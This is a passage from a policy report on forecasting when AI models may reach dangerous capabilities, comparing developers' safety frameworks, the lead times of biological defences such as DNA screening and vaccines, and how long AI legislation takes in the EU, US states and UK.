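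Under the template, security that could stop most thieves must be in place before the developer trains a model that reaches the cyber tier, while checks on users can wait until release. METR kept the timelines section when it added SB 53's requirements to the template in November 2025. A company could therefore use one document for both sets of rules and include the timing estimates in the version it publishes in California.

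### Forecasts in companies' own policies

OpenAI made forecasting part of its safety policy before the EU did. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a revision, described the framework as a process for tracking and preparing for advanced capabilities. The revision kept one important use of forecasts, requiring extra safeguards during development for a model "forecasted to reach" Critical.

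That clause doesn't give outsiders a date, and OpenAI itself decides when it applies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI (2026), this framework remains the foundation of its approach, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the public clearer tiers but omits the 2023 promise to forecast.

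Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a narrower kind of forecast: an informal estimate of how much a model's test results might improve before the next full assessment. Because the estimate covered only months, it was useful for deciding whether a model already needed safeguards, but not for planning a data centre. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that system of assessments with regular risk reports and the roadmap. The change gave outsiders target dates for safeguards and one public date for a capability, but it removed a fixed procedure that made the company forecast each time it tested a model. Anthropic also has less reason to forecast well, because it no longer has to stop work if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

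### Problems with self-reported forecasts

The Code doesn't require developers to give the probability of a range of dates, and without it the range is hard to use. "Between one and four years" could cover the middle half of the developer's distribution, or the middle 90 percent. With a lognormal distribution, the 10th percentile is about month 6 in the first case and month 14 in the second. A 12-month project meant to finish by that percentile should have started almost six months ago in the first case, but can wait another two months in the second. Developers can reasonably reply that a wide range reflects real uncertainty, but METR's three percentiles would express the same uncertainty in a form that planners can use.

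Vague thresholds are harder to fix. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares companies' 2025 policies and finds that most of their thresholds were qualitative. xAI had a numerical threshold for biology and chemistry, under which its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. But this measures how often a model refuses as well as what it knows. A model trained to refuse reliably could stay below the limit indefinitely while its knowledge of biology grew, so a health ministry would learn very little from a forecast of when the model would exceed the limit.

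If a company publishes the precise date when it expects a capability, competitors could infer when it plans to launch its next model, and its share price could move if it is listed. These are good reasons to keep exact schedules private, but they don't justify withholding every estimate. A company can publish a wide range of dates for a capability without naming a model or explaining its methods. Confidentiality also keeps the estimates from those who need the most time to prepare, such as vaccine makers.

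Combining companies' forecasts could protect their individual plans. In March 2026, a group of signatories led by the AI Office discussed merging the forecasts into one view of the industry, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. CADE's report on the group's next meeting, in July, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), mentions no further work on joint forecasts. The group instead discussed monitoring released models, and clauses that let a company go ahead because a competitor has released something unsafe. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

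Defenders need to know when any company's model will first reach a tier, but each company estimates only when its own will, so a combined forecast can't just average their answers. Suppose three developers each report a 30 percent chance of reaching the tier within a year. If their chances are independent, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will reach it. If all three depend on the same scientific advance, the chance is closer to 30 percent. The AI Office would need the developers' stated assumptions as well as their dates to tell which case is more realistic.

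If a developer reports that it expects to cross a capability threshold soon, it may have to add safeguards or restrict a release under Measure 4.2, so it has a reason to report a later date. The developer also helps decide when a model counts as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, but another company might wait for stronger proof and then claim that its late forecast was correct.

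Companies also have a reason to forecast early dates, because saying that powerful AI is close attracts investors and staff. But Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were almost the only people who had not underestimated recent progress, so their forecasts are worth collecting despite the conflict of interest. The AI Office can compare a company's confidential estimate with its six-month outlook and its executives' public statements. If a chief executive promises investors automated research next year while the company's framework puts it three years away, the AI Office should ask the company to explain the difference.

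The Code doesn't require anyone to check whether past estimates were right. It comes closest in Measure 4.1, which tells developers to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set a safety margin. Public forecasters face more scrutiny. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers to a survey about AI in 2025 with what happened.

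The rule for choosing a readiness date can also be used to score a developer's reported 10th percentile. The developer loses one point for each month that the crossing comes after its stated date and nine for each month that it comes before, so it expects to lose the fewest points by reporting its true 10th percentile. In the earlier lognormal example, with a median of 24 months, a developer that reports month 11 can expect to lose about 20 points. If it reports month 24 to make the danger look further away, it can expect to lose about 46. The score removes the reason to predict late only if it has consequences, for example because the AI Office publishes it, and if someone other than the developer decides when the crossing happened.

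One crossing before a forecast's 10th percentile date would prove little, since this should happen one time in ten even when forecasts are sound. If four out of ten crossings came that early, the chance of sound forecasts producing this result would be only about 1 percent, assuming that the crossings were independent. They often won't be, because one year of unexpectedly fast progress can make every developer's forecasts too late. The AI Office already receives each new version of a signatory's framework, with its date and the reasons for any change, so it could start checking forecasts against outcomes without asking companies for more forecasts.

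## Biological defences and the time they need

Even if a health ministry knew exactly when AI models would cross a biological capability threshold, it might not have time to prepare, because most defences against an outbreak take longer to build than the warning time developers have given so far. Filters on AI models are quicker to build, but they prevent misuse only of the models that have them. Public defences also work against an attacker who uses an unfiltered model or no AI at all. Some of these defences stop attackers from getting dangerous genetic material, while others detect an outbreak sooner or reduce the number of people it infects.

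### Two dates to plan for

Planners should assume that models have already crossed the threshold of helping novices, and that any defence not yet working is late for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their stricter biological safeguards in 2025, and open-weight models tend to catch up with the leading models within a year.

OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists in 2025, although most of Williams and colleagues' specialists had predicted that this would happen after 2030. Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, says AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory skills. A ministry relying on the specialists' forecast that began a five-year programme in early 2025 would have thought it was on schedule but finished almost five years late.

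At the next biological threshold, a model could replace a rare specialist or help an expert create a new kind of threat. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have not published a date for this, so a planner has to rely on a forecast of other capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If biological capabilities advance as quickly, a leading model might cross the threshold around the end of 2027, and open-weight models might follow about six months later, in mid-2028. Biological capabilities could advance more slowly, since experiments with living things take longer than programming. But mid-2028, only 18 months away, is still a reasonable deadline for a cautious planner.

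### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Private groups developed nucleic acid screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Getting governments to require its use has taken much longer.

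In the United States, the White House published a framework on 29 April 2024 that told recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. The replacement was due in about three months but took 18. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the White House issued it on 5 November 2026 and that it takes full effect in October 2027, about three and a half years after the first framework was published.

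The new policy is stricter than the old one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, verify the screening tools and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Laboratory machines that print DNA must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But NIST can do its work only if it has the money, so the October date could slip too.

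The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in the term that begins in January 2027 that would cover every supplier and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. If Congress acted in March 2027 and the department met its deadline, the rules would be ready in March 2028. If suppliers then got 11 months to comply, as they do under the federal policy, screening would become compulsory for all US sales in about February 2029, eight months after the planning date.

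In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening of DNA synthesis orders (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Industry opposition is therefore not the main obstacle. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) also finds support in both US parties but warns of gridlock in Congress. Hopkins expects a US rule could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers.

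The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. In July 2026 it planned to decide within 12 months whether to make screening a legal duty, according to its progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). In August, ministers were considering amending existing laws (The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026)). If the decision comes in July 2027, it will come between two and a half and three and a half years after the guidance, and Parliament will still have to pass any new law.

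The European Union is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for DNA-printing machines (White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*). Health ministers held only a first policy debate on it in June 2026 (Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*). Most of the proposal concerns investment, manufacturing and faster approval of medical products, so a dispute over any of these could delay the screening rules.

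Partial coverage helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. Even if the field meets these targets on time, that will be more than a year after mid-2028.

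### Detecting an unknown pathogen

Most laboratory tests look for a pathogen that a doctor already suspects. Metagenomic surveillance sequences all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find new or engineered pathogens. By July 2026, 18 NHS sites were setting up or running this kind of test for patients with severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. If an outbreak doubles every three days, responding two days sooner means about 37 percent fewer infections when the response begins.

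The sequencing machines are already on the market. The lead time comes from setting up services in each hospital, agreeing on how to report results, and connecting hospital data to the national health agency. Only eight large hospital sites were sending data to the agency's analysis platform. In a pilot last winter, the platform found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90 percent of about 900 samples.

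The UK government wants 30 active sites by July 2027. The network grew from 10 sites to 18 in about a year, and at that pace it would reach 30 in early 2028, which is still before the planning date. But England alone has more than 200 NHS trusts, so a 30-site network could miss an outbreak until a patient reached one of its hospitals. Sewage monitoring covers whole populations, but the UK's 31-site system tests for 12 chosen pathogens and could miss others.

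Early detection helps only if officials can act on it. If a country has no masks, tests or treatments ready, it can still warn people to stay at home, but this does a lot of harm if the alarm is false.

### Masks, clean air and far-ultraviolet light

Protective equipment requires no new research, so its lead time consists entirely of production, delivery and storage. Suppose a country wants to give five million essential workers a new disposable respirator every day for six months. It would need 900 million, and a factory that makes a million a day would take almost two and a half years to produce them. Reusable respirators would take much less time to supply, because each worker needs one mask and some spare filters. A government that places its order during a pandemic has to compete with other governments for the same factories.

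The UK published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, with about £1 billion for health protection. Its commitments for 2030 include replenishing the stockpiles and signing supply contracts. Officials are still refining plans for distributing equipment from the warehouses. Those plans take only months, and hospitals would have little use of the stockpiles without them.

Cleaner indoor air also protects people before anyone has identified the pathogen. In a room with well-mixed air, the amount of airborne virus is inversely proportional to how fast it is removed. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and portable filters add the equivalent of four more changes, the amount falls by two-thirds. A hospital can buy filters within weeks, but fitting out England's roughly 24,000 schools at 100 a week would take more than four and a half years.

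Far-ultraviolet light could clean the air faster than most ventilation systems. Its wavelengths damage microbes but barely penetrate the outer layers of skin and eyes, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. Researchers have less evidence on exposure over many years, and the lamps produce some ozone, so good ventilation is important. Manufacturers would have to make many more lamps, and building authorities would need standards for installing them. The UK government currently provides little support for related technology. It has launched a £2 million innovation competition that includes protective systems other than drugs and vaccines, but the money also has to cover detection and medicines.

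### Broad-spectrum drugs

A broad-spectrum antiviral acts on many viruses, for example by blocking a process that a family of them shares. Doctors could give it to patients before anyone had designed a drug for a new pathogen.

The speed at which COVID-19 treatments became available depended heavily on earlier work. Within 157 days of the viral genome's publication, British researchers found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid already in hospitals, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. The first antiviral pill for COVID-19, molnupiravir, received UK authorisation 663 days after the genome's publication, even though scientists had developed the compound before the pandemic. Developing a drug from scratch typically takes a decade or more.

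Few broad-spectrum drugs are close to ready. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* describes treatments as a critical gap, with less funding and fewer candidates than before. Across drugs, vaccines and tests, most candidates are stuck in phase 1, the first stage of human trials. AI may find promising compounds faster, but it can't shorten the months that researchers need to observe patients. Manufacturers must then build a stockpile, because a drug available only in trial quantities will not help in the first weeks of an outbreak.

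### Vaccines

Vaccines have two lead times. Before an attack, a country can build factories, prepare trial networks and test vaccines against related viruses. The rest of the work can't begin until scientists know the pathogen. For COVID-19, that second period was the fastest in history:

| Event | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the viral genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
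| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer start large trials | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Pfizer reports that its vaccine works | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
| UK authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| Half of UK adults have had a first dose | 20 March 2021 | 434 |
| About half the world's people have had a first dose | Early November 2021 | About 665 |

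Pfizer's vaccine was the first that a regulator authorised after a large trial. Russia had approved one in August 2020 without waiting for such a trial.

Designing the vaccines took days, and human trials took most of the 326 days. The large trials finished quickly, partly because so many people were catching the virus. A team at the University of Cambridge has since used AI to design an entire vaccine meant to protect against families of viruses. Faster design alone saves little time, but a vaccine that covers a virus family could go through its first trials before an outbreak.

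The 100 Days Mission, an international effort that began in 2021, aims to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, this is "not yet achievable in many areas". The Secretariat's scorecard shows that research funding has fallen for most pathogens and depends heavily on the United States.

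An Ebola outbreak tested this system in 2026. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 17 May over a strain that scientists had identified in 2007, and urgent calls for vaccine proposals followed. In June the UK was still committing money to research on treatments and rapid tests for the strain. Work on bird flu is further ahead. A trial of an mRNA vaccine with about 4,000 volunteers began in April 2026, before any pandemic.

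Even if a vaccine arrives in 100 days, most people will wait longer for a dose. The UK needed 108 days after authorising its first COVID-19 vaccine to give half its adults a first dose. At that speed, a vaccine authorised after 100 days would reach half of adults after 208 days. People in poorer countries would wait longer still. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any COVID-19 vaccine.

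Factories are the part of this work that governments can finish in advance. Moderna's centre in Oxfordshire, which can make mRNA vaccines at scale, opened in September 2025, 33 months after the company and the government completed their agreement. A similar centre agreed today would open around September 2029.

### What would be ready by mid-2028

The table compares each measure with the planning date. The times for equipment, air and drugs are rough estimates.

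| Measure | Lead time from December 2026 | Depends mainly on | Ready by mid-2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US screening, federally funded buyers | 10 months | Federal policy, NIST's tests | Yes, if the schedule holds |
| US screening, all buyers | At least 26 months | New law, then new rules | No, unless suppliers act voluntarily |
| UK screening law | 7 months to a decision, then a bill | New law | Possibly |
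| EU screening law | Unknown, negotiations under way | New law | Unlikely |
| Metagenomics at 30 NHS sites | 7 to 14 months | Hospital services, data sharing | Yes |
| Metagenomics across the NHS | Several years | Hospital services, funding | No |
| Respirators for essential workers | 6 to 30 months | Manufacturing, storage | Yes, if reusable |
| Air filters in priority buildings | 3 to 12 months | Manufacturing, installation | Yes |
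| Air filters in all schools | 4 to 5 years | Manufacturing, installation | No |
| Far-ultraviolet light in wide use | Several years | Safety evidence, standards, lamps | Trial sites only |
| New broad-spectrum drug | 5 to 10 years or more | Trials, manufacturing | No |
| New mRNA vaccine centre | About 33 months | Construction, contracts | No |
| Vaccine for a new pathogen | 326 days after the genome for COVID-19, target 100 | Trials, then manufacturing | Cannot start before the outbreak |

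A government that wants protection by the planning date should therefore order reusable respirators and filters first, while it starts the slower work. Respirators and filters can reduce infections during the months before a vaccine arrives. Screening laws also need early attention because, although they cost little to draft, each year that a legislature fails to act delays completion by a year.

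If AI reaches the higher threshold in mid-2030, two years later than assumed, a vaccine centre started now would be ready and US screening could cover all buyers, but most new drugs would still be in trials. If AI reaches it in mid-2027, a year earlier than assumed, even the new federal screening policy would not yet be in full effect.

### Starting before confirmation

A trial to confirm that a model gives biological attackers real help can take longer than the adaptation window, so governments that wait for the results may start too late. The research group Active Site began a large laboratory trial in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, about eight months later. Suppose a similar trial starts on the day a leading model crosses a threshold, and open-weight models follow in six months. The capability would be widely available two months before the results were published.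 A 12-month project that began on publication would finish 14 months after the capability became widely available.

By then, newer models would also have replaced the one in the trial. Trials are still useful for deciding how much to spend and which attackers to worry about, but they are too slow to use as the signal to start work.

### Uplift trials and practical bottlenecks

Active Site's trial is the best evidence that hands-on work still limits attackers. The group gave 153 people with little laboratory experience harmless tasks that stood in for parts of an attacker's work. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

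People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that these volunteers had a working laboratory, supplies and no need for secrecy. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and supplies in secret, and could fail at any stage. On this view, wide access to a capable model might come years before the first harm, and defences that are slow to build, such as vaccine factories, may still be finished in time.

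But with only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. Researchers would have needed over 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. The volunteers with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

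Another trial, by Scale AI, SecureBio and other researchers, tested work that people can do at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and they outscored experts on most of the tests that had expert results. The two findings are compatible if AI already supplies much of the knowledge but practical skill remains scarce.

Practical laboratory skill may not stay scarce. The UK government reports that robotic laboratories are automating experiments and that new technology is making the skills for high-risk research cheaper and easier to acquire. The need for practical skill also doesn't stop people who already have it, and the users in the cases Anthropic described in September 2026 were scientists.

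A planner should therefore treat the bottleneck as a possible extension of the deadline. That possibility justifies starting projects that would finish after mid-2028, but it is a weak reason to postpone them. Williams and colleagues' median estimate is a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, or at least 1,500 deaths a year on average. If a set of defences would prevent half of these, each year of delay would mean at least 750 more deaths on average, not counting deaths the defences would prevent in natural outbreaks.

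## How long legislation takes and how governments use forecasts

Compulsory screening of DNA orders can't begin until a legislature acts, and neither can audits or most other duties on AI developers. Three American states recently took 11 to 21 months to get from a first bill on advanced AI to a first duty, and the European Union took almost four years. Forecasts of when AI would become dangerous seem to have had little influence on any of these timetables.

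### From proposal to first duty

| Law | Proposed | Passed | In force | First duty | Months from proposal to first duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | February 2025 (ban on certain uses) | 45 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 (safety frameworks, incident reports) | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 (safety frameworks, incident reports) | 21 |
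| Illinois's SB 315 | February 2026 | May 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (disclosure statement) | 11 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and legislators later replaced its contents. The table counts from February 2026, when a senator filed the AI proposal as a separate bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). California's 12 months exclude the earlier time spent on SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. California took 23 months if we count from that bill's introduction in February 2024.

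The first duty is often a small one. In January 2027 Illinois will require large developers to file a statement with their names, addresses and contacts. The more demanding duties come later, and the EU has postponed some of them:

| Duty | Original date | Current date | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | 51 |
| EU: fines for breaking those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | 63 |
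| EU: high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU: high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 87 |
| Illinois: safety frameworks and yearly audits | January 2028 | Unchanged | 23 |

EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported final approval of the postponement of the EU's rules for high-risk AI on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the first of them would have applied. The delay gave companies that had waited another 16 months, while those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU only gave itself more time and left the law's excessive demands in place.

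### Which step is slowest

Reaching political agreement took 37 of the first 45 months in the EU and about nine of the twelve months in California. California's developers then had three months to prepare, which was feasible because the law required little that was new, and many of them had already published safety frameworks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch" because it requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but not to meet any particular standard.

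New York's legislature took 11 weeks to pass the RAISE Act, and the governor took another six months to sign it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, state procedure gave the governor until the end of the year to decide, and a governor can use that time to negotiate changes. Kathy Hochul signed the bill, with significant changes, on 19 December 2025. The longest step was the one after that, because lawmakers chose to give developers another year before enforcement begins.

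Illinois was fastest, taking five months from filing to signature. Its legislators could borrow most of the text from California and New York, and they put it into a bill that was already before the Senate. Using an existing bill saves time but gives the public less time to read the new text.

Standards take longer than any of these steps. They turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into something an engineer can check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European Commission asked two standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The other standards are still unfinished.

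Secondary rules, which a regulator writes after a law has passed, can also take more than a year. Britain's Online Safety Act spent 19 months in Parliament. The regulator, Ofcom, then needed 17 months to write the first codes of practice and bring the first safety duties into force.

Regulators may not be ready either. The EU's postponement was partly due to delays in setting up national authorities. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois needs private auditors with expertise in the safety of advanced models, and few people have that expertise. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers hold a trial audit before 2028, which would also give auditors practice.

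A planner can therefore allow one to two years for a law that makes developers publish what they already do, but a law that sets a technical requirement could take five to seven. A law requiring developers to protect model weights would be one of the slower ones, because somebody would have to turn RAND's security levels into requirements that an inspector can test. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard could shorten that work.

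### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

International agreement can take much longer. Governments have spent 13 years at the UN in Geneva discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In November 2026 they agreed to develop rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *Killer robots* (2026). The agreement left the question open. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty.

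The 128 countries in these talks decide by consensus, so a few can hold up the rest. If they finish on time, they will have taken 15 years to agree on a text, and a binding treaty would still need ratification. If talks on advanced AI began in 2027 and took as long, they would produce a text in 2042.

Some treaties are much faster. Negotiations on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began in December 1986, and the treaty entered into force in January 1989. The main producers of the harmful chemicals supported it, and governments had already agreed on a general framework in 1985. Talks on AI could also move quickly if the United States and China both wanted an agreement, but a planner can't base a readiness date on that assumption.

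### Comparison with AI progress

Legislation takes several times as long as a new generation of models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 three months apart. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimates, it grows about 22-fold in the 21 months that New York's legislation takes. After the New York bill was introduced but before the law's first duty applied, OpenAI's models reached the company's High level in biology and then in cybersecurity, and OpenAI then announced that it could not rule out Critical.

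Developers' public warnings came one to five months before the models they concerned. Even Illinois would have been at least six months late if it had waited for such a warning before filing a bill.

When a law takes years to pass, legislators can account for technology that appears in the meantime. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. Legislators could add a chapter because they were still negotiating the law. If they had passed the original text in 2022, they would have had to amend it to regulate the models that now cause most concern.

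A cautious planner might assume that AI models will cross the next biological threshold at the end of 2027. To be in force by then, a law that took as long as California's would have to be introduced in the first days of January 2027, and one that took as long as New York's would have had to be introduced in March 2026. Illinois's audits begin just after the assumed crossing, and about a year after the date Anthropic is planning for in its work on automated research. The first audit reports will appear later.

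### How forecasts reach governments

Governments mostly receive measurements and trends, and have to estimate for themselves when dangerous capabilities will arrive. The AI Security Institute tests models before and after release and publishes how fast their abilities are growing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found that DeepSeek's were behind. Officials could use such comparisons to estimate the adaptation window, though a comparison at one date doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

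The *International AI Safety Report* brings together research for many governments. The California Assembly committee that analyzed SB 53 for legislators cited the 2025 edition's projection that some models would use roughly 100 times as much training computation in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The committee's analysis also mentioned the scenario *AI 2027*, predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and experts who doubted them.

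These forecasts did not make the bill stricter or faster. The same analysis lists amendments that narrowed it to answer its opponents. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They took away the Attorney General's power to update who the law covers. The forecasts may still have helped win votes for the weaker bill, but the analysis doesn't connect the forecasts to any of its dates.

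There are few documented cases of a predicted date changing a law, a budget or an official timetable. The closest recent example is the NCSC's advice in December 2026 to patch exposed systems within hours, which accompanied its forecast about open models in 2027. The agency could act quickly because it didn't need a vote to issue advice. But the AI Security Institute's test results were already alarming, so the NCSC might have given the same advice without the forecast.

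The EU and New York changed the timetables of their AI laws for reasons other than forecasts. The EU postponed its dates because standards and authorities were not ready in time, and New York delayed enforcement to give developers time to prepare. Both did so although AI was progressing faster than most forecasters had expected.

Governments will soon have more information that could support a forecast. The three state laws require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months. The summaries can cover models that the public hasn't seen, but they are confidential and need not include the dates when developers expect models to cross capability thresholds.

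### Britain's plans and the new US Congress

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Business Quarter reported that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

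This order puts what is often the slowest step first. If the compact takes until the end of 2027 and a bill then moves at the speed of the Online Safety Act, the bill's first duties would apply around the start of 2031. The government could draft the bill during the talks and leave the details that depend on the compact to secondary rules. Burnham's warning included no date, so it offers little help in deciding whether 2031 would be too late.

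In the United States, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. The administration might accept a federal law only if it replaced the state laws.

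Congress already has some bills to work from. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing of advanced models by the Department of Energy. According to CIO Dive, the department would also collect information on the likelihood of harmful events, so the bill could give the government a regular source of forecasts. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the senators would have to introduce this one again. Even if it moved as fast as California's legislation, it would not take effect until early 2028, and the department would then have to set up the testing programme.

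### Drafting laws for uncertain dates

Legislators who don't know when a threat will arrive can write a law that adjusts after it has passed.

**Thresholds that a regulator can update.** SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As methods improve, developers need less computation for the same capability. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that this efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, by January 2028 a developer could match a January 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 3.5 × 10^25, and the law would not cover the new model. If efficiency triples every year, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations would be enough.

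CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces an earlier version of the bill, which let the Attorney General update its definition of covered models. The final law only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting on 1 January 2027. If the legislature then acts as quickly as it did on SB 53, a new definition will apply from January 2028. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold itself, unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. This is much faster, but it lets officials bring new companies under a law without a new vote, and companies may lobby the regulator as hard as they lobbied the legislature.

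New York's new office has broad power to make rules and can add reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It could probably require developers to report when they expect their models to cross dangerous capability thresholds, without another law. Companies could challenge such a rule in court, and the office would need staff who could judge the forecasts.

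**Duties triggered by capability.** A duty that begins when a model reaches a stated capability needs no predicted date. The state laws use a weak form of this approach. Each large developer sets its own thresholds and the safeguards that follow in a framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. But the developer can also change the framework, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A company about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change afterwards. The legislature would close this gap if it set the threshold itself, but regulators would need a reliable way to confirm that a model had crossed it. A safeguard with a long lead time would also still be late unless work on it had begun before the model reached the threshold.

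A restriction with an expiry date does less damage if the threat never arrives, but it may end too soon. Under the earlier lognormal forecast, which has a median crossing date 24 months away, a two-year ban has an even chance of expiring before the crossing. To have a 90 percent chance of still being in force then, the ban would have to last about 52 months. Renewal can also fail for reasons unrelated to the threat. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed at the end of September 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget, and Congress didn't revive it until November.

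A law can include a clause requiring its review, but the review doesn't oblige anyone to change the law. Illinois's emergency management agency must recommend any updates by January 2029, two years after the state's law takes effect. If legislators then took as long as they did with the original law, the changes would take effect around the end of 2029. California's yearly reviews begin sooner, but a year is still a long interval when capabilities can double in five months. Legislators could add a trigger for an early review, for example when the AI Security Institute or its American counterpart reports that the pace of progress has doubled. They would have to choose the measure of progress in advance, and the test behind it might no longer be useful by the time they needed it.

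## Lessons from missile defence, weapons acquisition and cryptography

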